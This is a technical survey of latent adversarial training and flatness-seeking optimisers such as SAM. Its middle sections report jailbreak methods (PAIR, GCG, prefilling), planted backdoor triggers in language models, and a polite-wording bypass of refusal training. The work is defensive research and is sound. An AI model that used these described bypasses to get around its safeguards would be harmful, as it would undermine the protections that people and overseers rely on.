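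| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

The CIFAR-10 gain held under 100 PGD steps and under attacks that do not use the network's gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of it. AutoAttack, which came later, would be a harder test. The direction of the perturbation mattered, since Gaussian noise on the same features gave 46.99%, no better than the comparison network. A single FGSM step on the features gave only 48.83%.

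*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) addresses single-step adversarial training. It perturbs several hidden layers at once, using the gradient at each, and derives the penalty on the loss that these perturbations approximate.

In text, the method began as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary data. Miyato and colleagues trained a recurrent network to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB collection. They perturbed the embeddings with one gradient step and tuned its Euclidean radius on held-out reviews. The error rate was 7.39% without perturbations and 5.91% with a variant that also uses unlabelled reviews and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. Random noise helped less than any of the adversarial methods. Miyato and colleagues explicitly did not propose the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds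 to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

Two methods from 2020, SMART and FreeLB, applied embedding perturbations to language models such as BERT. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, SMART uses the perturbations to make the model smoother in embedding space, which improves generalisation, and FreeLB trains the model to give the same output when its embeddings shift.

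### Failures that nobody has found yet

Casper and colleagues instead used feature perturbations to guard against unforeseen failures. Developers can train against an attack only if they know about it, and many failures depend on inputs they never think to try. An extreme case is a trojan, or backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Perturbing the hidden features might produce the internal state that the trigger would cause, without anyone having to find the trigger.

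To test this, they planted eight trojans in each network and fine-tuned it on clean data with untargeted PGD attacks on either the input or a hidden layer. For text, the "input" attack perturbed the embeddings. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they attacked the features just before the final averaging step and tested the network on 18 types of attack that training had not used. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by natural objects, the advantage was only 1.5%.

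Results on language were weaker. In DeBERTa, a text classifier, attacking layer 3 of 24 gave latent training an advantage of about 1%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, attacking layer 4 of 32 removed trojans better than embedding training did on one fine-tuning dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same. Some settings of both methods even entrenched the trojans. The case for using untargeted latent training against unknown failures is therefore good for images but weak for text generation.

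### Targeted attacks on language models

The targeted version did better. Sheshadri and colleagues worked on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They perturbed the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each piece of text that every layer reads and adds to. They did this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to steer the model towards a harmful reply, then trained the model to make a refusal more likely. They chose the radius of the perturbation by sweeping over settings.

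The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The PAIR attack uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string to append to the request. Prefilling starts the target model's reply with compliant words. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and feature attacks |
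|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Ordinary refusal training stops most GCG attacks, but PAIR attacks succeed more often after it than before. The last column combines embedding and feature attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the feature attacks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, and adding feature attacks gave the best robustness on average. The full method used nine times the computation of ordinary refusal training. R2D2, which trains on text that GCG generates, used more than 700 times as much as the full method.

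They also took five language models with planted backdoors and fine-tuned them towards harmless replies while attacking the hidden features at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Ordinary fine-tuning, without feature attacks, did little against most of the triggers. For one trigger, a harmlessness score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 2.78 with feature attacks. Without the trigger, the same model scored 4.13 with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.92 with feature attacks. Training with feature attacks also made deleted knowledge somewhat harder to restore by later fine-tuning.

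Xhonneux and colleagues attacked only the embeddings of tokens, which are words or parts of words. They let each prompt token's embedding move within a Euclidean ball with a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding size, and took ten attack steps. On Zephyr-7B, the PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of requests after this training, compared with 40% after R2D2 training, which took 299 times as much computation. A variant that trains on pairs of good and bad replies stopped every attack in the main comparison on Phi-3-mini. These tests used only 40 harmful requests. All the models lost some general ability. Among versions of the small model Gemma with different settings, the most robust had no useful ability left.

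Robustness to these embedding perturbations transferred to real text. Fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness, and across trained versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under GCG at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### Low-rank and layer-wise training

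Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make latent training more efficient or apply it to new problems. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the options most clearly. They turned language models into classifiers and attacked them by appending ten tokens to each text. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews.

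| Training perturbs | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Computation per step (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 97% | – |
| Real text (R2D2) | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embeddings | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| Hidden features, updating all weights | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| Hidden features, low-rank correction | 98% | 15% | 140 |

Full latent training attacked the last 20 tokens at layer 4, with a radius of 1.0 and eight steps. It gave the best robustness and the lowest clean accuracy. The low-rank version froze the original weights and learned a small correction to the features at layer 8, confined to 64 directions, so the number of parameters it trained was only 0.0066% of the model's total. It also attacked layer 4 with eight steps, but with a radius of 0.5. To save further computation, it searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons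 removed. On a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, correcting only the last token left GCG with a 61% success rate, while correcting the last 20 reduced it to 26%. The correction also did poorly in very late layers, where the perturbation has already spread.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained on random perturbations instead of optimised ones. They first added random vectors to one layer at a time while a model was answering harmful requests. For 96% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model produced unsafe text for at least one choice of layer. They call these perturbations small, but their formula gives each random vector the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to, and so the same Euclidean length. Relative to the vectors they perturb, that is 10 to 20 times the radius Xhonneux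 and colleagues used.

Their layer-wise patch training needs no search. It trains the model for 20 steps to keep its original replies while random vectors of this kind disturb the vulnerable layers. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the average attack success rate around the weakest layer fell from 29% to 9%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91% to 87%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell only from 35% to 28%. Gu and colleagues blended the trained weights with the original ones until accuracy on a common-sense test was within five points of the original, so the modest loss of ability is partly due to that choice. The model that judged safety agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. On separate collections of harmful requests, the effect ranged from large to negligible. Unsafe replies fell from 63% to 16% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on one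 collection, but only from 45% to 44% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on another.

Independent tests suggest that targeted latent training does reduce a model's general ability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method that adjusts selected features while the model is running. Latent training reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other method was about as safe and kept markedly more of the model's general ability. Latent training also fixes the trade-off between safety and ability permanently, whereas users of the other method can vary the strength of the adjustment.

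Other recent work changes the goal of the attack. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) perturbs hidden features to push the model toward agreeing with undesirable statements about its personality, and trains it to keep disagreeing. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use latent training to stop a model from repeating private text in its answers.

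### From a feature radius to an input radius

Users can change a network's input but not its hidden features, so the value of latent training depends on how the two are related. One direction is simple. Let $L_\varphi$ again be the feature extractor's maximum stretching factor, or Lipschitz constant, here near $x$. An input perturbation $\delta$ then moves the features by

$$u=\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x),\qquad \|u\|\le L_\varphi\|\delta\| .$$

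If $\|\delta\|\le\tau/L_\varphi$, this $u$ is inside the feature ball, so the maximum over the feature ball already covers it. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\tau/L_\varphi}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|u\|\le\tau}\ell\big(G(\varphi(x)+u),y\big).$$

Loss stability under feature perturbations of radius $\tau$ therefore guarantees stability under input perturbations of radius $\tau/L_\varphi$. Inflating the features by a factor $c$ also multiplies $L_\varphi$ by $c$, so the same feature radius guarantees stability only for an input radius $1/c$ as large.

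The guaranteed radius can be very small. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so a feature radius of 1 covers all such shifts only if $L_\varphi$ is at most about 0.57. Latent training alone does not limit $L_\varphi$, which is a good reason to attack the input as well, as Kumari and colleagues do. They estimated local stretching factors and found that adversarial training on inputs lowered the factor for the whole network, but they found no such pattern for the layers after a given split.

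The guarantee is also one-sided, because the feature ball and the set of features that inputs can reach have different shapes. Suppose $\varphi$ has two inputs and two features, and multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1. It maps an input ball of radius 0.1 to an ellipse that extends 1 unit along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. A feature ball of radius 1 contains the whole ellipse, but 99% of the ball's area lies outside the ellipse, and training protects against changes in the second feature 100 times larger than any allowed input can cause. A ball of radius 0.01 avoids this excess but covers only a hundredth of the movement along the first feature, so no single radius suits both features.

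### Perturbations that no input produces

Over-protection results from a ball that is too large in some directions. Casper and colleagues note that each layer usually has hidden states that no real input can produce. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, but an unrestricted perturbation can make them negative. Casper and colleagues therefore clip perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, which keeps each value plausible, though the combination of values may still be implausible.

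By the chain rule, the input gradient is $J^{\top}p$, where $p$ is the feature gradient. If $p$ is large but $J^{\top}p=0$, the loss rises steeply in a direction in which no small change to the input can move the features. Latent training flattens this slope anyway, using capacity that could have gone towards clean accuracy. It can also push the classifier towards wrong answers. In the networks that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Training on a ball around "good" that was large enough to include "bad" would push the classifier to treat the two words alike, unless it moved them apart.

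Some over-protection is deliberate. A trojan's trigger is a real input, but the developer does not know it and so cannot tell in advance which hidden states matter. Training against a large ball of perturbations makes it more likely that those states are covered. The lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K are consistent with over-protection reducing the model's abilities, but they do not show how much of the drop comes from protecting states that can never occur, since ordinary fine-tuning on refusals can also reduce a model's abilities.

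### Inputs that leave the ball

Under-protection is more dangerous because it does not show up in the training loss. A real change to the input can move the features further than $\tau$, and the network may fail there even if the latent robust loss is close to zero. The problem is worst for text, which cannot change by a small amount. If two word embeddings have average length and are at right angles, replacing one word with the other moves the embedding by 1.4 times that length, which is 14 to 28 times the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with. A ball of that radius probably contains few other words, if any, so the training objective does not guarantee the robustness to real text that they measured.

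They also found that it can fail when a request is worded politely. Their models, like the one trained with R2D2, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, as in the training data, but to answer the same requests when they began with "Could you please". Polite wording hardly changes the meaning of a request, but it evidently moved the features to a region that training had not covered.

He and colleagues measured a more severe failure on PasswordMatch, a synthetic task whose inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so appending ten tokens changes them a lot. After full latent training of Pythia-1.4B, GCG still succeeded 88% of the time, barely below the 92% it reached with no defence, while R2D2 reduced its success rate to 4%. On the longer IMDB reviews, latent training did better than R2D2, with a success rate of 14% against 19%. Training on real adversarial text takes far more computation,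 but it covers the features that this kind of attack produces because it computes them from the attack itself.

Duddu and He use latent training to target word-for-word leaks of private text. A model can still reveal a secret in other words, so they add a separate monitor that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary.

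## How flatness-seeking optimisers work and how flatness is measured

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often improves accuracy on new data, but researchers disagree about whether flatness is the reason and even about how to measure flatness.

### One SAM step

Each step uses two gradients. Foret and colleagues first compute the gradient of the batch's loss at the current weights $w$ and rescale it to length $\rho$:

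$$v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}.$$

This is a single-step attack like FGSM, but on the weights and with the Euclidean norm. They then compute a second gradient at $w+v$, go back to $w$ and descend from there:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+v),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The loss $L=\tfrac12(10w_1^2+w_2^2)$, for example, is steep in $w_1$ and shallow in $w_2$. At the point (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 0.1). With $\rho=0.05$, SAM's ascent step leads to about (0.150, 0.105), where the gradient is about (1.50, 0.105). SAM therefore moves 50% further than ordinary gradient descent in the steep direction and only 5% further in the shallow one.

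The method approximates the true maximum with one gradient step. It also makes a second approximation by ignoring, in the descent step, that $v$ depends on $w$. Accounting for that dependence requires second derivatives. When Foret and colleagues included them in a first experiment, the results got worse, and they could not explain why.

A SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, so the competing runs were allowed twice as many epochs. SAM still produced lower error. It reduced the error of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%, and that of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. The gain was much larger with corrupted labels. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly changed, accuracy on clean test images was 68.8% with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM.

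### What SAM penalises

A Taylor expansion in the weights gives the loss at the end of the ascent step:

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2+\tfrac12\rho^2\,\hat g^{\top}H\hat g ,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient rescaled to length one. To first order, SAM adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. This term cannot favour one minimum over another, because the gradient is zero at all of them. That leaves the curvature term, which is at most $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$, with $\lambda$ again the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

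Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that SAM's updates lower $\lambda$ when each gradient covers the full training set. This is not obvious, since the gradient need not point in the most curved direction. They also show that an optimiser that exactly minimised the loss at the end of the ascent step would instead favour minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low, whatever the largest one is. Near a minimum, SAM's first gradient is tiny, but the ascent step still has length $\rho$, so the second gradient is comparatively large and the descent step overshoots, most of all in the most curved direction. The weights then bounce from side to side in that direction, which aligns the gradient with it.

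A simple valley shows how SAM reduces curvature. Let $L=\tfrac12 a(s)z^2$, where $z$ is the position across the valley and $s$ the position along its floor. Every point with $z=0$ is a minimum, with curvature $a(s)$. Ordinary gradient descent stops at the floor, but SAM still computes its second gradient at a distance of about $\rho$ up the valley wall, where the loss has a slope of $\tfrac12 a'(s)\rho^2$ along the valley. Each step therefore shifts the weights by about $\tfrac12\eta\rho^2a'(s)$ towards lower curvature. Wen and colleagues' general result has the same form, with $\lambda$ in place of $a$. Their proof assumes that the minima form a connected surface and that $\rho$ and $\eta$ are very small.

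With one example per batch, SAM provably lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues, rather than the largest eigenvalue. If a network with a single output fits an example exactly, that example's Hessian has just one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. Lowering this eigenvalue one example at a time therefore lowers the trace of the average Hessian. The alignment that both proofs rely on is not guaranteed with the intermediate batch sizes that people use.

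In practice, SAM finds much flatter minima. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training of a wide residual network and 1.0 after SAM. SAM also finds these minima quickly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained image networks normally and switched to SAM near the end. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. Across their experiments, a short final phase of SAM also gave nearly the same flatness. In their analysis for a squared loss, SAM escapes the minimum reached by ordinary training exponentially fast, then settles in a flatter part of the same valley.

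### A separate perturbation for each small group

Foret and colleagues derived SAM from a bound on the loss on new data. With high probability, this loss is no greater than the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights, plus a term that grows with $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$. The bound uses a single perturbation for the whole training set. Their code computes a separate one for each group of $m$ examples, and the corresponding measure is m-sharpness:

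$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{\|v_k\|\le\rho}\big[L_k(w+v_k)-L_k(w)\big],$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on group $k$ and $K$ is the number of groups. Smaller groups make this quantity larger. Suppose two examples have equal and opposite gradients. To first order, no shared perturbation can raise their average loss, but separate perturbations raise each loss by $\rho$ times the length of its gradient. At $m=1$ every example has its own worst case, as in adversarial training.

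Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy, and that m-sharpness predicted generalisation better as $m$ fell. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with no weight perturbation, with random perturbations, with one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, and with a separate worst-case perturbation for each group of 128 examples. Only the last method improved accuracy substantially.

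The bound's proof concerns random perturbations. Replacing them with the worst case only loosens the bound, and splitting the data into groups loosens it further. If the bound explained SAM's success, groups of 128 should have done worst, but they did not.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two simpler explanations for why small groups help. The first was that one step of gradient ascent finds the maximum more accurately for small groups. But taking ten steps brought no noticeable improvement and only halved the best radius on CIFAR-10, from 0.1 to 0.05. The second was that small groups change the behaviour of batch normalisation, a layer that standardises each feature using its mean and spread over the group. When they replaced it with a layer that works on each example alone, small groups still helped. They conclude that the objective itself probably steers training towards better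 solutions.

### Weight averaging and Entropy-SGD

Other methods look for flat regions without attacking the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average $\bar w$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar w\leftarrow \beta\bar w+(1-\beta)w .$$

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* tries values of $\beta$ up to 0.9975, at which the average covers roughly the last 400 steps. Training tends to oscillate around a minimum, so the averaged weights should be nearer its centre than the latest weights are.

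Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues proposed Entropy-SGD in 2016. It maximises local entropy, which is high when many nearby weight settings also have a low loss. The optimiser takes noisy gradient steps around the current weights and moves the weights towards the average of the points it visits. It is therefore more likely to settle in a wide minimum than a narrow one, even if the narrow one has a slightly lower loss.

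### Measures that disagree

The four most common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, its trace, the worst-case rise in loss within a radius, and the average rise under random perturbations. At a minimum, for a small radius, the largest eigenvalue determines the worst-case rise and the trace determines the average one. A random perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/2D$ on average, where $D$ is the number of weights. The measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. For example, suppose two networks have 100 weights each, and the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of zero at the first network's minimum, but 100 eigenvalues of 2 at the second's. The first minimum is sharper by largest eigenvalue (100 against 2), but the second is sharper by trace (200 against 100).

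| Measure | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 2 |
| Trace | 100 | 200 |
| Worst-case rise, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Average rise, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.005 | 0.01 |

B is flatter by the largest eigenvalue and the worst-case rise, and A is flatter by the trace and the average rise.

In a network with millions of weights, a random direction usually overlaps little with the few directions in which the loss rises steeply. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measures how far the robust loss rises under random and worst-case weight perturbations, and therefore uses much larger random ones. These can be half as long as a layer's weight vector, while the worst-case perturbations are at most 0.00075 times that vector's length.

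### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem with all four measures is that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) worked out how the Hessian changes when one layer's weights are multiplied by $\alpha$ and the next layer's are divided by $\alpha$. The second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and those within the second grow by a factor of $\alpha^2$. If the curvature is 4 along a first-layer weight and 1 along a second-layer weight, then $\alpha=10$ changes these values to 0.04 and 100. Increasing $\alpha$ can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs, and therefore without changing its accuracy on new data.

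Dinh and colleagues also examined Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's older definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Rescaling makes this volume infinite for every minimum of such a network, so the definition cannot be used to compare how flat they are.

However, increasing $\alpha$ flattens one layer and sharpens the other, so in the example the larger of the two curvatures never falls below 2. Dinh and colleagues therefore show that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that flat minima can generalise badly.

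Batch normalisation removes even that limit. Doubling the weights that feed a batch-normalisation layer changes nothing, because the layer standardises the result, and no other layer has to compensate. If $L(sw)=L(w)$ for every $w$, differentiating twice gives $H(sw)=H(w)/s^2$. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measures this effect by rescaling all the convolutional layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-18:

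| Version | Robust test error | Largest eigenvalue | Average rise in robust loss | Worst-case rise in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights halved | 62.8% | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Original | 62.8% | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weights doubled | 62.8% | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The largest eigenvalue changes by almost exactly a factor of four each time, while the robustness does not change. Comparing the largest eigenvalues of two networks can therefore be a poor way to compare their robustness.

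The last two columns barely move because they use a neighbourhood that scales with the weights. For every layer $l$, the perturbation has to satisfy

$$\|v^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 .$$

Doubling the weights doubles the allowed distance and quarters the curvature. The rise in loss depends on curvature times distance squared, so the two effects cancel. The remaining differences come from random sampling.

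Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, point out that a limit for each whole layer is not enough. One can also rescale a single neuron, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten. How much this changes a layer's norm depends on the other neurons in the layer, so the layer's radius does not change by the right factor. Their adaptive sharpness usually scales the limit for each weight separately:

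$$\max_{\|v/|w|\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+v)-L(w),$$

where the division is entry by entry. A weight of 3 can then move three times as far as a weight of 1. Adaptive SAM is SAM with this neighbourhood. In their experiments, the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between test and training loss was 0.174 for the ordinary measure and 0.636 for the adaptive one. The difference was largest for weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the correlation rose from −0.297 to 0.534, as one would expect if the ordinary measure was mostly detecting the size of the weights. Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness also combines curvature with weight size, but for a single layer.

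Adaptive sharpness still responds to rescaling that changes the function. For example, doubling the last layer's weights doubles all the scores, which keeps the predicted labels the same but makes the network more confident. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss in the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so it falls from 0.09 at $p=0.9$ to about 0.001 at $p=0.999$. A network that fits its training data can therefore look flatter just by being more confident. For this reason, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measures sharpness both with and without first putting the scores on a standard scale.

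### Does flatness explain generalisation?

The original case for flatness is partly geometric and partly empirical. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the training loss. If the difference is a sideways shift of the loss surface by a distance $d$, the loss at a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in that direction rises by $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$, so it rises less at flatter minima. In 2016 Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Foret and colleagues also cite a comparison of 40 complexity measures by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, in which a sharpness-based measure correlated most strongly with generalisation.

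Most of this evidence came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, comparing only networks with the same architecture and training data. One group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness had either almost no correlation with test error or a negative one, so in some comparisons the flattest models did worst. The researchers also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of unusual sentences, the models' error ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

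Training of large models often stops before they reach a minimum, and the gradient term can then dominate the worst-case rise in loss. To rule this out, one study trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between flatness and generalisation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the scores were standardised. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

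Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda>2/\eta$, the distance grows, so training with a high learning rate cannot settle in a sharp minimum. High learning rates often help when training starts from scratch. But they also examined 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, and found that those fine-tuned with high learning rates were worse at recognising sketches and other unusual pictures, probably because fine-tuning had damaged features learned during pretraining. The flatter versions also did worse on these pictures, so flatness went with good generalisation when training from scratch but with bad generalisation when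 fine-tuning CLIP.

A flatter minimum can generalise worse, even when SAM finds it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared SAM with batches of 1,024 to ordinary training with batches of 128. SAM found the flatter minimum, but its CIFAR-10 error was 6.80%, against 6.17% for ordinary training. When both methods used the same batch size, m-sharpness ranked them correctly by error.

These results refute the general claim that flatter networks generalise better. Flatness may still be informative among networks trained in nearly the same way, and the pull towards flat minima may still be useful. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) argues that a closer look at training supports the case for flatness. The random noise in mini-batch gradients is strongest in steep directions, so it drives the weights out of sharp minima more readily than out of flat ones, although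 uneven noise in the labels can reverse this preference. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most theoretical guarantees into two families. One consists of bounds like the one behind SAM, and the other starts from the $2/\eta$ limit and shows that the minima it allows generalise, in some cases because their weights are small.

Whether the second kind of guarantee holds depends on the loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study small networks with one input and two classes. Earlier work had shown that, with a squared loss, any network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, Qiao and Wang construct arbitrarily flat networks that fit any labels. If the score at each of $n$ evenly spaced training points has size $\gamma$ and the right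 sign, the largest eigenvalue is at most of the order of $(n^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$. For ten points and $\gamma=20$, this expression is about $4\times10^{-6}$. A network can therefore memorise random labels and still sit in a very flat region, because its predictions are extremely confident. The construction shows that a flat network can fail to generalise, which Dinh and colleagues' rescaling leaves open.

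Qiao and Wang also show that flatness limits how sharply the network's function can bend where the true class probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Between the leftmost and rightmost of these uncertain regions, they prove a nearly optimal guarantee for flat solutions, provided the network already generalises to some degree. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches such solutions.

SAM may also help for reasons other than flatness. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analyse it under the logistic loss in networks that multiply each input by one weight per layer and add up the results. With one layer, SAM ends up favouring the same direction as gradient descent. With two layers, the methods can favour different features, even on a single training example with a small feature of 1 and a large feature of 2. Gradient descent makes the network rely on the large feature.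 A variant of SAM that uses the maximum norm shrinks the contribution of any feature whose weights start below $\rho$. If $\rho=1$ and the weights start at 1.5 for the small feature and 0.5 for the large one, the network ends up relying on the small feature alone.

Standard SAM, which uses the Euclidean norm, eventually favours the same direction as gradient descent if its loss goes to zero. Earlier in training, it can rely on small features first and shift to larger ones later. Moon and colleagues attribute this to rescaling the gradient to length $\rho$, which strengthens small features early in training. Real training stops after a finite time, so SAM may leave a network using features that gradient descent would have neglected, and some of SAM's gain in accuracy could come from those features.

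## When a feature perturbation equals a weight perturbation

A layer multiplies its weights by the features that reach it, and everything after the layer depends only on the product. The same change in the product can therefore come from the features or from the weights. Most theoretical claims that flat minima resist adversarial examples start from this fact. A weight perturbation can reproduce a feature perturbation exactly for a single example, but across a whole training set this works only for some perturbations, and generally not for attacks chosen separately for each example.

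### One example

Write the network as $f(x)=g(wh)$ again, with hidden features $h=\varphi(x)$. Petzka and colleagues perturb the features with a square matrix $A$, which changes $h$ to $h+Ah$. The product becomes

$$w(h+Ah)=wh+wAh=(w+wA)h .$$

Perturbing the features by $Ah$ thus has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by $wA$. This is exact, however large $A$ is and however nonlinear $g$ is. For instance, making every feature 10% larger has the same effect as making every weight 10% larger.

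An attack adds some vector $u$ to the features, and for one example a suitable matrix always exists. Since $h^{\top}h=\|h\|^2$, the matrix $A=uh^{\top}/\|h\|^2$ turns $h$ into $u$, provided $h$ is not zero. The matching weight change is

$$v=wA=\frac{(wu)\,h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad vh=wu .$$

Many other weight changes satisfy $vh=wu$, but Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) show in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* that this one is the shortest. Its length is $\|wu\|/\|h\|$, which is at most $\|w\|\,\|u\|/\|h\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the largest factor by which $w$ stretches a vector.

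This lets us compare a feature radius with a weight radius, which otherwise have no common unit. A feature radius $\tau$ corresponds to a weight radius of at most $\|w\|\tau/\|h\|$. If $\|w\|=2$, $\|h\|=10$ and $\tau=1$, the weight radius is 0.2. If the loss on this example stays low for every weight change within 0.2, it also stays low for every feature change within 1.

Not every weight change can be reproduced by a feature change. A weight change $v$ adds $vh$ to the layer's output, and a feature change $u$ does the same only if $wu=vh$. Such a $u$ normally exists for a last layer with ten rows and 512 columns, but normally not for a layer with more outputs than inputs, because the vectors $wu$ then fill only part of the output space.

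### Many examples share the same weights

With $n$ examples, one weight change has to satisfy $vh_i=wu_i$ for all of them. If two pictures have the same features and the attacks push their scores in opposite directions, no weight change satisfies both equations. If the features are only similar, the weight change may have to be much larger. Suppose a layer computes one score, two pictures have features $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, and the attacks raise the first score by 1 and lower the second by 1. A weight change of length about 1 reproduces either attack alone. The only weight change that reproduces both is $(1,-20)$, which is about 20 times as long.

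If the feature vectors are linearly independent, a solution always exists, though its norm may be very large. But a layer with 512 inputs can have at most 512 linearly independent feature vectors, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each row of $v$ would have to satisfy 50,000 equations with 512 unknowns. In general, that is possible only if the feature changes are consistent with one another, as they are when they all come from one matrix, with $u_i=Ah_i$.

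Zhang and colleagues compare input and weight perturbations informally. In a linear layer, perturbing the input changes the output by the weights times the perturbation, and perturbing the weights changes it by the perturbation times the input. They infer that robustness to weight perturbations should also help against input perturbations. This inference is sound when each input has its own weight perturbation, but SAM's objective applies the same weight perturbation to many inputs.

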